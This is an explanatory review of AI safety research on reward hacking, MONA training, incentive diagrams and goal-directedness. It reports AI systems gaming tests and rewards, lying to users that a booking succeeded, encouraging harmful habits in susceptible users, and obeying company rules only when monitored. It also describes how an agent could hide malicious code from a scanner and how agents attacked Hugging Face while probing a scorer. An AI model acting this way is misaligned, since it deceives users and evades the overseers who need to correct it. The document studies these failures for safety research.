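Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the published data and code. In the data for agents trained with the PPO algorithm, ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes and MONA agents in none. This check confirms the reported result but did not independently repeat the PPO training.

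Heath also replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. His best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. He trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million, and he ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so these runs don't show whether learned approval is safe.

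### Why the overseer shouldn't look at the outcome

An overseer who doubts she can predict an action's effects might prefer to see them before she rates it. Waiting to rate the action adds the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → r_A to the graph, which creates the control incentives on later states.

In the flattery example, suppose her approval for a round equals the discounted scores that follow it. Writing is then worth 70 and flattery 72, so the agent flatters her, as it would under ordinary training.

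A perfect forecast of later scores has the same effect. The researchers prove that if the approval reward equals the later reward expected under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. But if the highest measured reward comes from a hack, the optimal policy is to hack. MONA therefore protects people from such a hack only where the overseer disapproves of it or can't foresee how it would raise the measured reward.

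The researchers list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | She rejects good plans that she doesn't understand |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | It may foresee a high score without telling her that the score comes from a hack |
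| She finishes the task herself and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
| She lets the agent finish in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| She lets the agent finish in the real world | This is the same as ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second method to be right in many cases and use it in their main experiments. In another experiment, ordinary training taught a language model to pass on a loan applicant's nationality in disguised form. MONA prevented this, but the behavior returned when approval was based on a frozen model's decisions.

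Methods for training language-model agents often rely on outcomes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about each step, so rewarding individual steps has become a central problem. Human ratings of every step are expensive. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), earlier work on agents typically used Monte Carlo estimates instead, which rate a step by sampling how the task could continue from there. *TRCA* (2026) describes other methods, which assign credit to earlier steps once the attempt is complete. Using either kind of rating as an approval reward would reintroduce the incentives that MONA is meant to remove.

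*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists step-by-step supervision and MONA as remedies for reward hacking by agents. But step-by-step rewards aren't enough without a short horizon. In the test-writing experiment, the ordinary agent received a separate rating for its tests and still learned to write useless ones, because training added the later reward to that rating.

### Misleading approval, lost performance and other goals

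Under the theorem, the agent still has a control incentive on the approval reward. It can increase that reward by making an action look more useful than it is, for instance by adding a persuasive but false account of what its research will achieve. The test-writing agent could also hack the reward within its second step by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output.

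The researchers propose making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. They argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect. For a very capable agent, though, the largest step the overseer can judge might be too small to be practical.

MONA may also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance. When the measured reward is exactly what people want, as in Go, rejecting such moves makes the agent perform worse and brings no benefit.

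MONA agents can still outperform their overseers. Suppose the approval for an action is the reward that an expert would earn by taking over after it. In each state, MONA picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. The expert's own action is one of the options, so the agent's choice is at least as good if the expert takes over afterwards. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that chooses this way in every state earns at least as much as the expert and can earn more, whereas an agent that only imitates the expert cannot.

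In 2025, the researchers advised developers to rely on better monitoring before turning to MONA, because they thought reward hacking was probably still detectable and fixable before it did catastrophic harm. They expect monitoring to become insufficient as agents improve. In their example, an agent rewarded for profit discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary training then penalises the agent whenever the scanner catches it, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't seem any more useful to the overseer.

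The theorem concerns what MONA training rewards, so it gives no guarantee about goals that a model has acquired elsewhere. A language model might learn an aim from its earlier training and pursue it over many steps. The researchers also cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a system trained short-sightedly could still learn to optimise within its own reasoning. An agent might also reach a hack by accident if the first step looked useful, though the researchers think such accidents are much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

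### Does short-sighted training stay short-sighted?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether setting the discount factor to 0 makes an agent ignore later rewards, as it is supposed to. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learner changes its own future inputs, as a recommender does when it changes its users' tastes. The paper defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the learner wouldn't learn the behaviour more often than chance, however long it trained.

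Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one, which it can't observe:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, much as flattery gives up reward now for more later. Steady cooperation averages 0 per step, and steady defection averages −0.5. A short-sighted agent with γ = 0 should always defect, so it fails the test if it cooperates.

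Agents trained with REINFORCE and γ = 0 almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which copies of the best fifth of the agents replace the worst fifth at regular intervals. The recommender test of path-specific objectives also used this kind of selection. The individual agents still learned with γ = 0, but large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. The effect also appeared in a simple prediction task.

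Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. Selection at the end of an interval can reward an agent for the effects of its earlier actions. Selection can also favor cooperation that is correlated with a benefit but didn't cause it, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too and is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

Q-learning can make the second mistake without any selection. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often on the previous step, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent whose policy changes slowly mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5, so cooperation can look as good as defection or better in its records. When the researchers chose starting conditions to encourage cooperation, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents with γ = 0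 ended up cooperating most of the time. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

The two actions are correlated because both depend on the current policy, much as the action and the query were in the Q-learning version of decoupled approval. An agent that could see its previous action would find that defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows of the table. Similarly, an agent that can't see its overseer's beliefs might attribute a high score to today's flattery when yesterday's flattery caused it.

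These results suggest how a developer could accidentally undo MONA. If she trains many agents one step at a time but keeps copying those with the highest total scores, she selects for agents whose early steps set up later rewards. Choosing once among finished agents would select for this behaviour much less strongly than population-based training, which selects many times and copies what the agents have learned.

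Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moved networks between groups of users in the recommender test and here moves agents between copies of the game. When one agent cooperates, the next agent in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperation no longer gives an agent an advantage over the others. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

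Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests change faster and further. Swapping the recommenders between groups of users didn't noticeably reduce this change. The researchers think the groups had become too different for the same recommendations to suit them all.

The equivalent for human oversight would be to rotate agents among overseers so that no agent benefits from having flattered a particular person. This might help if the overseers judge work in similar ways. If their standards differ a lot, rotation could make it harder for the agents to learn what good work is.

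## Testing whether a system is an agent and what it aims at

Incentive analysis starts from a diagram with one node for a decision and another for the utility that the decision serves. The company that trains the report-writing agent can identify both from its own training code. This is harder with a system that somebody else built or that has several trained parts. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and others propose an experimental test, based on the definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

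### Mechanism nodes

Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second node, called its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the policy. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second, and these arrows may form loops.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse learns over many rounds. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, is an intervention on a variable. Changing q in every round is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt to it. The table gives the mouse's chance of getting the cheese under different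 mechanisms.

| p | q | If it chooses right | If it chooses left | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

The discovery procedure has three steps:

1. For each pair of nodes, mechanisms included, hold all the other nodes fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other one changes, draw an arrow to it.
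2. Mark an arrow from W's mechanism to V's as terminal if it passes two checks. V's mechanism must still respond when W no longer affects anything else, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything.
3. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, label V a decision and W a utility. Nodes connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The first two rows of the table show that the mouse's policy responds to the ice, and the first and third show that it responds to the cheese. In the fourth row, the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese, and the mouse stops responding to the ice. Its position matters to it only as a means to the cheese, so the arrow from the position's mechanism is not terminal. In the last row, the mouse's choice has no effect, and the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is. Getting the cheese has no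 further effects to cut off, so the arrow from its mechanism passes both checks. The procedure labels the choice a decision and getting the cheese its utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can impose any function on any variable. In the proof, the experimenter makes each variable on the path from a decision to its utility copy the one before. If the experimenter then reverses the last function, the agent reverses its choice, which reveals the terminal arrow. Because the proof also assumes that only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms, it can't show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent, which remains a matter of definition.

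### A system in training and the same system frozen

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will behave as before, so by this definition it isn't an agent on its own. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system is an agent during training, but the policy it produces generally isn't one after training stops.

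In the earlier strict-reader example, a frozen policy keeps producing flattery even when flattery no longer raises the score. An experimenter who tested only the frozen policy would conclude that it isn't an agent, and might miss that training had selected the flattery for its effect on the reader. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the process that created the system. A frozen language model is less clear-cut because it may adapt to a change that a user describes in the prompt.

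### Mistakes that the mechanisms expose

The recommender earns reward for predicted clicks. If its designers trained the click model on past users, a change in how people react to posts changes the model's predictions, and therefore the policy. The mechanism graph shows this as a path from the opinion's mechanism through the reward's mechanism to the policy. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not this path exists, so the absence of a path in it from the user's changed opinion to the reward doesn't establish that the recommender has no incentive to control her opinions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no mechanism except a decision's has an incoming arrow. This condition applies to every result in the field that relies only on a graph.

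Another mistake is to treat one part of a system as the whole agent. In actor-critic learning, a critic predicts the reward of each action, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's objective is accuracy. If the analyst draws the critic as the only agent, the state of the world doesn't lie on the path from its prediction to its objective, so the system seems to have no incentive to influence the world. The discovery procedure finds two agents here, so the single-agent tests don't apply. A coarser diagram that merges the two into one agent shows the expected control incentive on both the state and the reward.

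The procedure can fail in ways that matter for oversight. When a human and a robot share one utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it merges them into a single agent. It can also miss an agent that gains reward only through another agent's adaptation, such as a system that benefits only because its overseer changes her rules in response to its policy. The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Leaving out the score, for example, makes the reader's judgement look like what the agent aims at for its own sake.

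### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this test gives only a yes or no, and that its answer depends on which nodes the analyst labels as mechanisms. They measure instead how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some utility U predicts what it does. For one decision with n options, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

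MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | o) − log(1/n)]

where o is what the system observes and π_β chooses each option d with probability proportional to exp(β E[U | d, o]). The number β describes how reliably an imagined optimiser picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best. The formula finds the β that best predicts the real system, then subtracts the accuracy of a random guess.

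Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, which requires β = log 2. The prediction's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β can be negative.

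MEG is zero if the decision can't affect the utility. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a set of variables blocks every path from the decisions to a target, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. In the three-round report diagram, the reports affect the rewards only through the reader's feedback, so an agent pursuing reward there will appear at least as goal-directed towards the feedback as towards the rewards.

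One test of the measure used a grid of 40 squares, where an agent heads for a corner beside a cliff. A near-optimal agent scored 2.4 for the true reward when a tenth of its actions were random, and 0.2 when half were. The corresponding scores were 26.1 and 2.9 when a neural network was used to find the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. Widening the goal from one square to three cut an optimal agent's score for the true reward from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

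The measure can't separate a goal from a side effect. The earlier recommender scores 0.69 both for clicks and for making the user's opinion strong, even though its polarising post changes her opinion only as a side effect. The discovery procedure would distinguish the two, because retraining would drop the post if it stopped attracting clicks but not if it stopped changing opinions.

MacDermott and colleagues list further limits. The tester has to run other policies in the same environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough. A system can score low because nobody measured the variable it was pursuing. Any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would mean little.

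### Do language models use what they can do?

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be applying the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-capability return − random return)

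In an invented example, random choices build a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would build one of 17.5 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. The model achieves 2 cm of the possible 2.5 cm improvement over random choices, so its score is 2/2.5 = 0.8. A model with modest abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could take unlimited noisy measurements. The researchers first asked it to estimate a single block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made errors of this size but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two equal towers. In some of them, a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and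 passages from Wikipedia interrupted it.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once before going ahead. Longer conversations didn't explain most of the drop in measurements for the Gemini models, the only ones checked for this.

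The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its estimated ability.

These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to be brief, a goal that competes with careful measurement. A high score doesn't show full effort either. The researchers inferred ability from the subtasks, so a model that held back equally on the subtasks and the whole task would appear fully goal-directed.

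*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, testing whether that activity contains information about the goal. The agent's behaviour was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals, but robust to changes in the environment that didn't make the task harder.

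### What a robust agent must know

An agent can manipulate its overseer deliberately only if it has some grasp of what affects her. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that performs well enough under enough different conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment. The theorem's main assumptions are:

- The decision affects utility directly, not by changing anything else that matters to utility.
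- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does well under every intervention of a certain kind on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of these interventions. It may know which one has occurred.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices by finding the conditions under which they switch. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients she can't test. Treating is worth 1 if the patient is ill and −1 if not, and leaving the patient alone is worth 0. We want to know how often exposure to an infection causes illness, but we can only watch her decisions. We tell her that a fraction m of her patients are certainly ill and that all the others have been exposed. If exposure causes illness with probability r, she should treat when

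m + (1 − m)r > 1/2

If she starts treating at m = 0.375, r must be 0.2. We then repeat the exercise with patients who haven't been exposed. If she now switches at m = 0.444, their rate of illness is 0.1, so exposure doubles the rate.

If the agent is optimal, the method recovers the causal graph and all its probabilities for almost every choice of functions and probabilities. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under such changes.

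The first assumption excludes most of the cases that matter for oversight. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a report that affects its score through the reader's judgement. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be extended to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and others turned to agents that act over many steps. These agents accept a wide range of goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "reach A, then B". An algorithm recovers the probability of each next state from the agent's policy. To see how choices between goals can reveal a probability, suppose an agent will push a stiff door 100 times and must first choose between two goals: that the door opens more than k times, or that it opens at most k times. A capable agent picks the more likely goal.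 If it switches from the first to the second when k reaches 65, the door opens about 65% of the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result for agents that see only part of their environment.

The 2025 paper also proves that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn these probabilities. An agent trained with MONA may therefore do well without knowing how its actions will later affect its overseer, though it could still have learned this elsewhere.

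In the 2024 theorem, "learning a model" means that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model. The theorem doesn't show that a neural network stores the model in a form anyone could find by inspecting it, but there is some evidence that networks can. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which had an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match.

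### Predicting behaviour in new situations

The world-model theorems rely on knowing what the agent would do under a very large set of changes, but overseers usually know much less. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on what it will do in a new environment. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

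The earlier pair of diagrams that matched in every record shows why this limit exists. Flattery raised the score through the reader's generosity in the first and directly in the second. An agent that believed either diagram would flatter the reader throughout training. Suppose the company then tells the agent that it has hired a reader whom flattery doesn't make generous. An agent that believed the first diagram would stop flattering, and one that believed the second would continue. The company couldn't predict which would happen from the original reader's records. Testing the agent with a few readers who respond differently would narrow the possibilities, provided the agent knew how they differed.

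A causal model of its overseer would help an agent flatter her, but it would help just as much in writing reports she can check easily, so having the model isn't evidence of either aim. We can't infer the aim from the 2024 theorem, because it takes the utility function as given. To find out whether a system flatters its overseer to raise its score, the company has to break the link between her judgement and the score, let the system learn about the change, and see whether the flattery stops.

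## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

A causal diagram can show that flattering an overseer would raise an agent's reward, but not that training will produce an agent that flatters. The agent may never try flattery during training, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen behavior that never occurs. In a hypothetical example, if a language model writes a flattering report once in a million attempts and training samples 100,000 reports, the chance that at least one is flattering is about 10%. Training may also stop short of the optimum, for instance because the developer's budget runs out.

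A model may also learn an aim that merely coincides with reward on the training tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a network that was meant to detect pneumonia but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Its answers looked right as long as the hospital was a good predictor of the disease.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

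The incentive tests treat reward as the agent's utility, but Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents usually do not pursue reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, in which reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and put it away. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because doing so would only train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

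Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, a policy that earns reward also reaches something red. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it didn't produce animals that pursue fitness as such. Turner also rejects an appeal to convergence theorems like those for Q-learning, because they require an agent to keep trying every action, which would soon destroy a robot in the real world.

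His claim is about an agent's primary aims, and he expects capable agents to have weaker, secondary aims involving reward. In 2022 he hadn't analysed systems that start out as pretrained language models. This omission is important here because a language model has read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Its reasoning may refer to them from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a high score.

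Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, agrees that a model trained by reinforcement learning need not have reward as its goal, but thinks it natural to expect goals close to reward. He adds that such models could behave very differently depending on which part of the reward process they care about. One might try to manipulate sensor readings, another might try to manipulate human ratings, and a third might target the numbers in a database. According to a forum question titled *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern goes further and argues that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

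Much of Turner's objection does not undermine incentive analysis, which can rely on the weaker assumption that training favours higher-scoring behaviour. A model may flatter its overseer because flattery scored well in training, even if the model does not represent the score at all. But the objection does limit what the analysis can predict once flattery stops raising the score, because a model that flatters only out of habit will continue until further training removes the habit. An experiment has to break the link between flattery and reward to distinguish such a habit from pursuit of the score.

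### Ratings from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to give replies like the approved ones and less likely to give replies like the disapproved ones. The updated model then held the next round.

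The model learned the harmful strategies within a few rounds, even though it already had safety training and behaved well at first in most of these situations, which could have kept it from finding them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking, which they could not check at the time. In the therapy setting, it encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted to hear that their habits were fine. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

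In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model had background information about each user. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. To see why such a small group can matter, suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 1 and good advice 0.3, while everyone else rates good advice 0.8. Giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 0.79, and switching to harmful encouragement for the susceptible 2% raises it to 0.804. The average gain is tiny, but the gain in each conversation with a susceptible user is 0.7, and the model learns from individual conversations.

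The path that predicts the booking result is reply → user's belief → rating → reward. The lie fits this path, but the experiment didn't hold the user's belief fixed to check whether the lie affected the rating through that belief. The comparison between groups of users is closer to a test, because the researchers varied how ratings depended on replies and the model treated each group accordingly. This is good evidence for reply → rating → reward, but not that the model gained by changing what people wanted, because the susceptible users already wanted encouragement.

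In the advice setting, the users hadn't made up their minds. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice. More users then made that choice, and those who did tended to give better ratings on the next turn. Here the model could increase its reward by changing the user, along the path reply → user's choice → later rating. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful action.

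Neither remedy tested worked reliably. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Discarding conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it led to subtler manipulation in place of lies. This fits a causal analysis, because a filter removes the reward only for replies it flags as harmful, so harmful replies it misses are still rewarded. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed no difference for the model that targeted 2% of users.

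When the researchers let the trained model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by citing the user's well-being. This fits Turner's picture fairly well, since the model had learned behavior that earned ratings without openly pursuing them. But written reasoning can be a poor record of what produces a reply, so this doesn't settle the question. The study also involved no real users, and training covered only one or two turns of conversation. Training with up to ten turns was too unstable to produce much additional harm.

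### From flattery to tampering

Williams and colleagues describe another 2024 experiment, by Carson Denison and others, that trained a language model on a carefully designed series of tasks to see whether it would progress from flattery to tampering with its reward. It did so only in very rare cases. The relevant path is action → reward function → reward, as in the Super Mario example. The rare cases are consistent with that path, but they can't show that the model tampered because doing so would affect its reward. Their rarity also suggests that the existence of a path is a poor guide to how often a model will use it.

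Exploiting a faulty test is a much smaller step, since the model only has to submit a bad answer that passes. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training. Højmark and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training.

The path submitted code → test result → reward predicts the hacking in the study, because a program that passes the test without solving the task gets the same reward as one that solves it. The path doesn't predict the wider misbehaviour, which has no effect on the reward for passing a coding test. That misbehaviour depends on how the model generalises, which a diagram of the training objective doesn't show.

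Inoculation prompting supports the same conclusion. In this remedy, developers word the training prompts so that the exploit counts as intended behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly reduces the wider misbehaviour, though undesirable generalisation can still occur. The exploit receives the same reward with either wording, so a difference in reward can't explain the improvement.

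Training a model beforehand to have good aims doesn't reliably protect it from a bad incentive. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against ever gaming an evaluation. They then trained the original model and two character-trained versions in coding environments with exploitable tests. They measured the effect on separate tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating.

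The original model's rate of cheating on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and mixing in a reward for following the constitution didn't reduce their cheating. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. But the character-trained models still cheated less than the original on short written tasks unlike the coding environments, so the earlier training kept some influence where the new reward had not applied directly.

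The rise in cheating is consistent with the path submitted code → test result → reward. A stricter experiment would also train a copy of the model on the same tasks with tests it could not exploit, to separate the effect of the exploit from the effect of more coding practice. The MONA test-writing experiment included a comparison of this kind, because its two training methods used the same rewards but credited them to different steps.

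### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

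The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve an odd statement about its grader in a prompt, or recognise the statement as a test and choose the answer it expects the evaluators to want. They applied the method to two snapshots from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
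|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The path here is action → grader's judgement → reward. When the documents changed the model's beliefs about how the grader judges actions, the model's choices changed too. This study tests its path more directly than the others in this section because it changes the model's beliefs about a link in the path, rather than only observing behaviour that the link could explain.

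The separate percentages are harder to interpret than the differences because all the documents discuss honesty. Both copies of the earlier snapshot broke the promise much less often than the same snapshot had before it read any documents. To check whether the later snapshot was simply more obedient to everyone, the researchers repeated the comparison on 14 coding evaluations with harmless style preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users and developers, while comparisons that left out the grader changed little. The strength of this trend varied between evaluations.

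They also compared two versions of a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In the ordinary version, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that other researchers had trained to exploit rewards, the shift was 86 points.

These results count against the idea that reward plays only a minor part in a trained model's aims. When the later o3 snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise even when that meant doing worse on the task. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. And o3 dates from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, especially since released models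 do have safety training.

Evidence about graders also comes from a real incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an effort to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The path action → scorer → score would predict this interest in the scorer, but a single incident can show only that the agents' behaviour fits the path.

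### Obeying only under supervision

In all the studies so far, training rewarded the bad conduct or something close to it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when it doesn't. They used invented documents and example tasks to give Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, a goal of helping all users as much as possible over time, a preference for its own continued operation as a means to that goal, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of this material showed the model behaving differently when watched.

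They then trained it to follow company rules that served users badly. The researchers monitored every training episode, so a model that always obeyed and a model that obeyed only when monitored would earn the same reward. Afterwards they measured how much more often the model followed the rules with monitoring than without. A difference of 0 means monitoring had no effect, and 1 means the model obeyed only when monitored.

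| Task | Company rule | Difference before training | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Push the paid plan, even if the free one fits | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Programming | Skip the error check for users who don't pay | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions | Withhold full answers on certain topics | 0.18 | 0.43 |

The training objective creates no response incentive on monitoring, because at least one optimal policy ignores it. The diagram therefore can't be used to predict which behaviour training will produce. That requires a second diagram, with the implanted aim as the utility. In that diagram, monitoring affects utility along the path monitoring → review → continued operation → help for future users.

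Suppose that breaking a rule gives the present user 1 extra unit of help. Under monitoring, it also has a 10% chance of ending a deployment that would provide 1,000 more units, so the model gains 1 unit at an average loss of 100. Without monitoring, the model can break the rule and gain the 1 unit with no risk.

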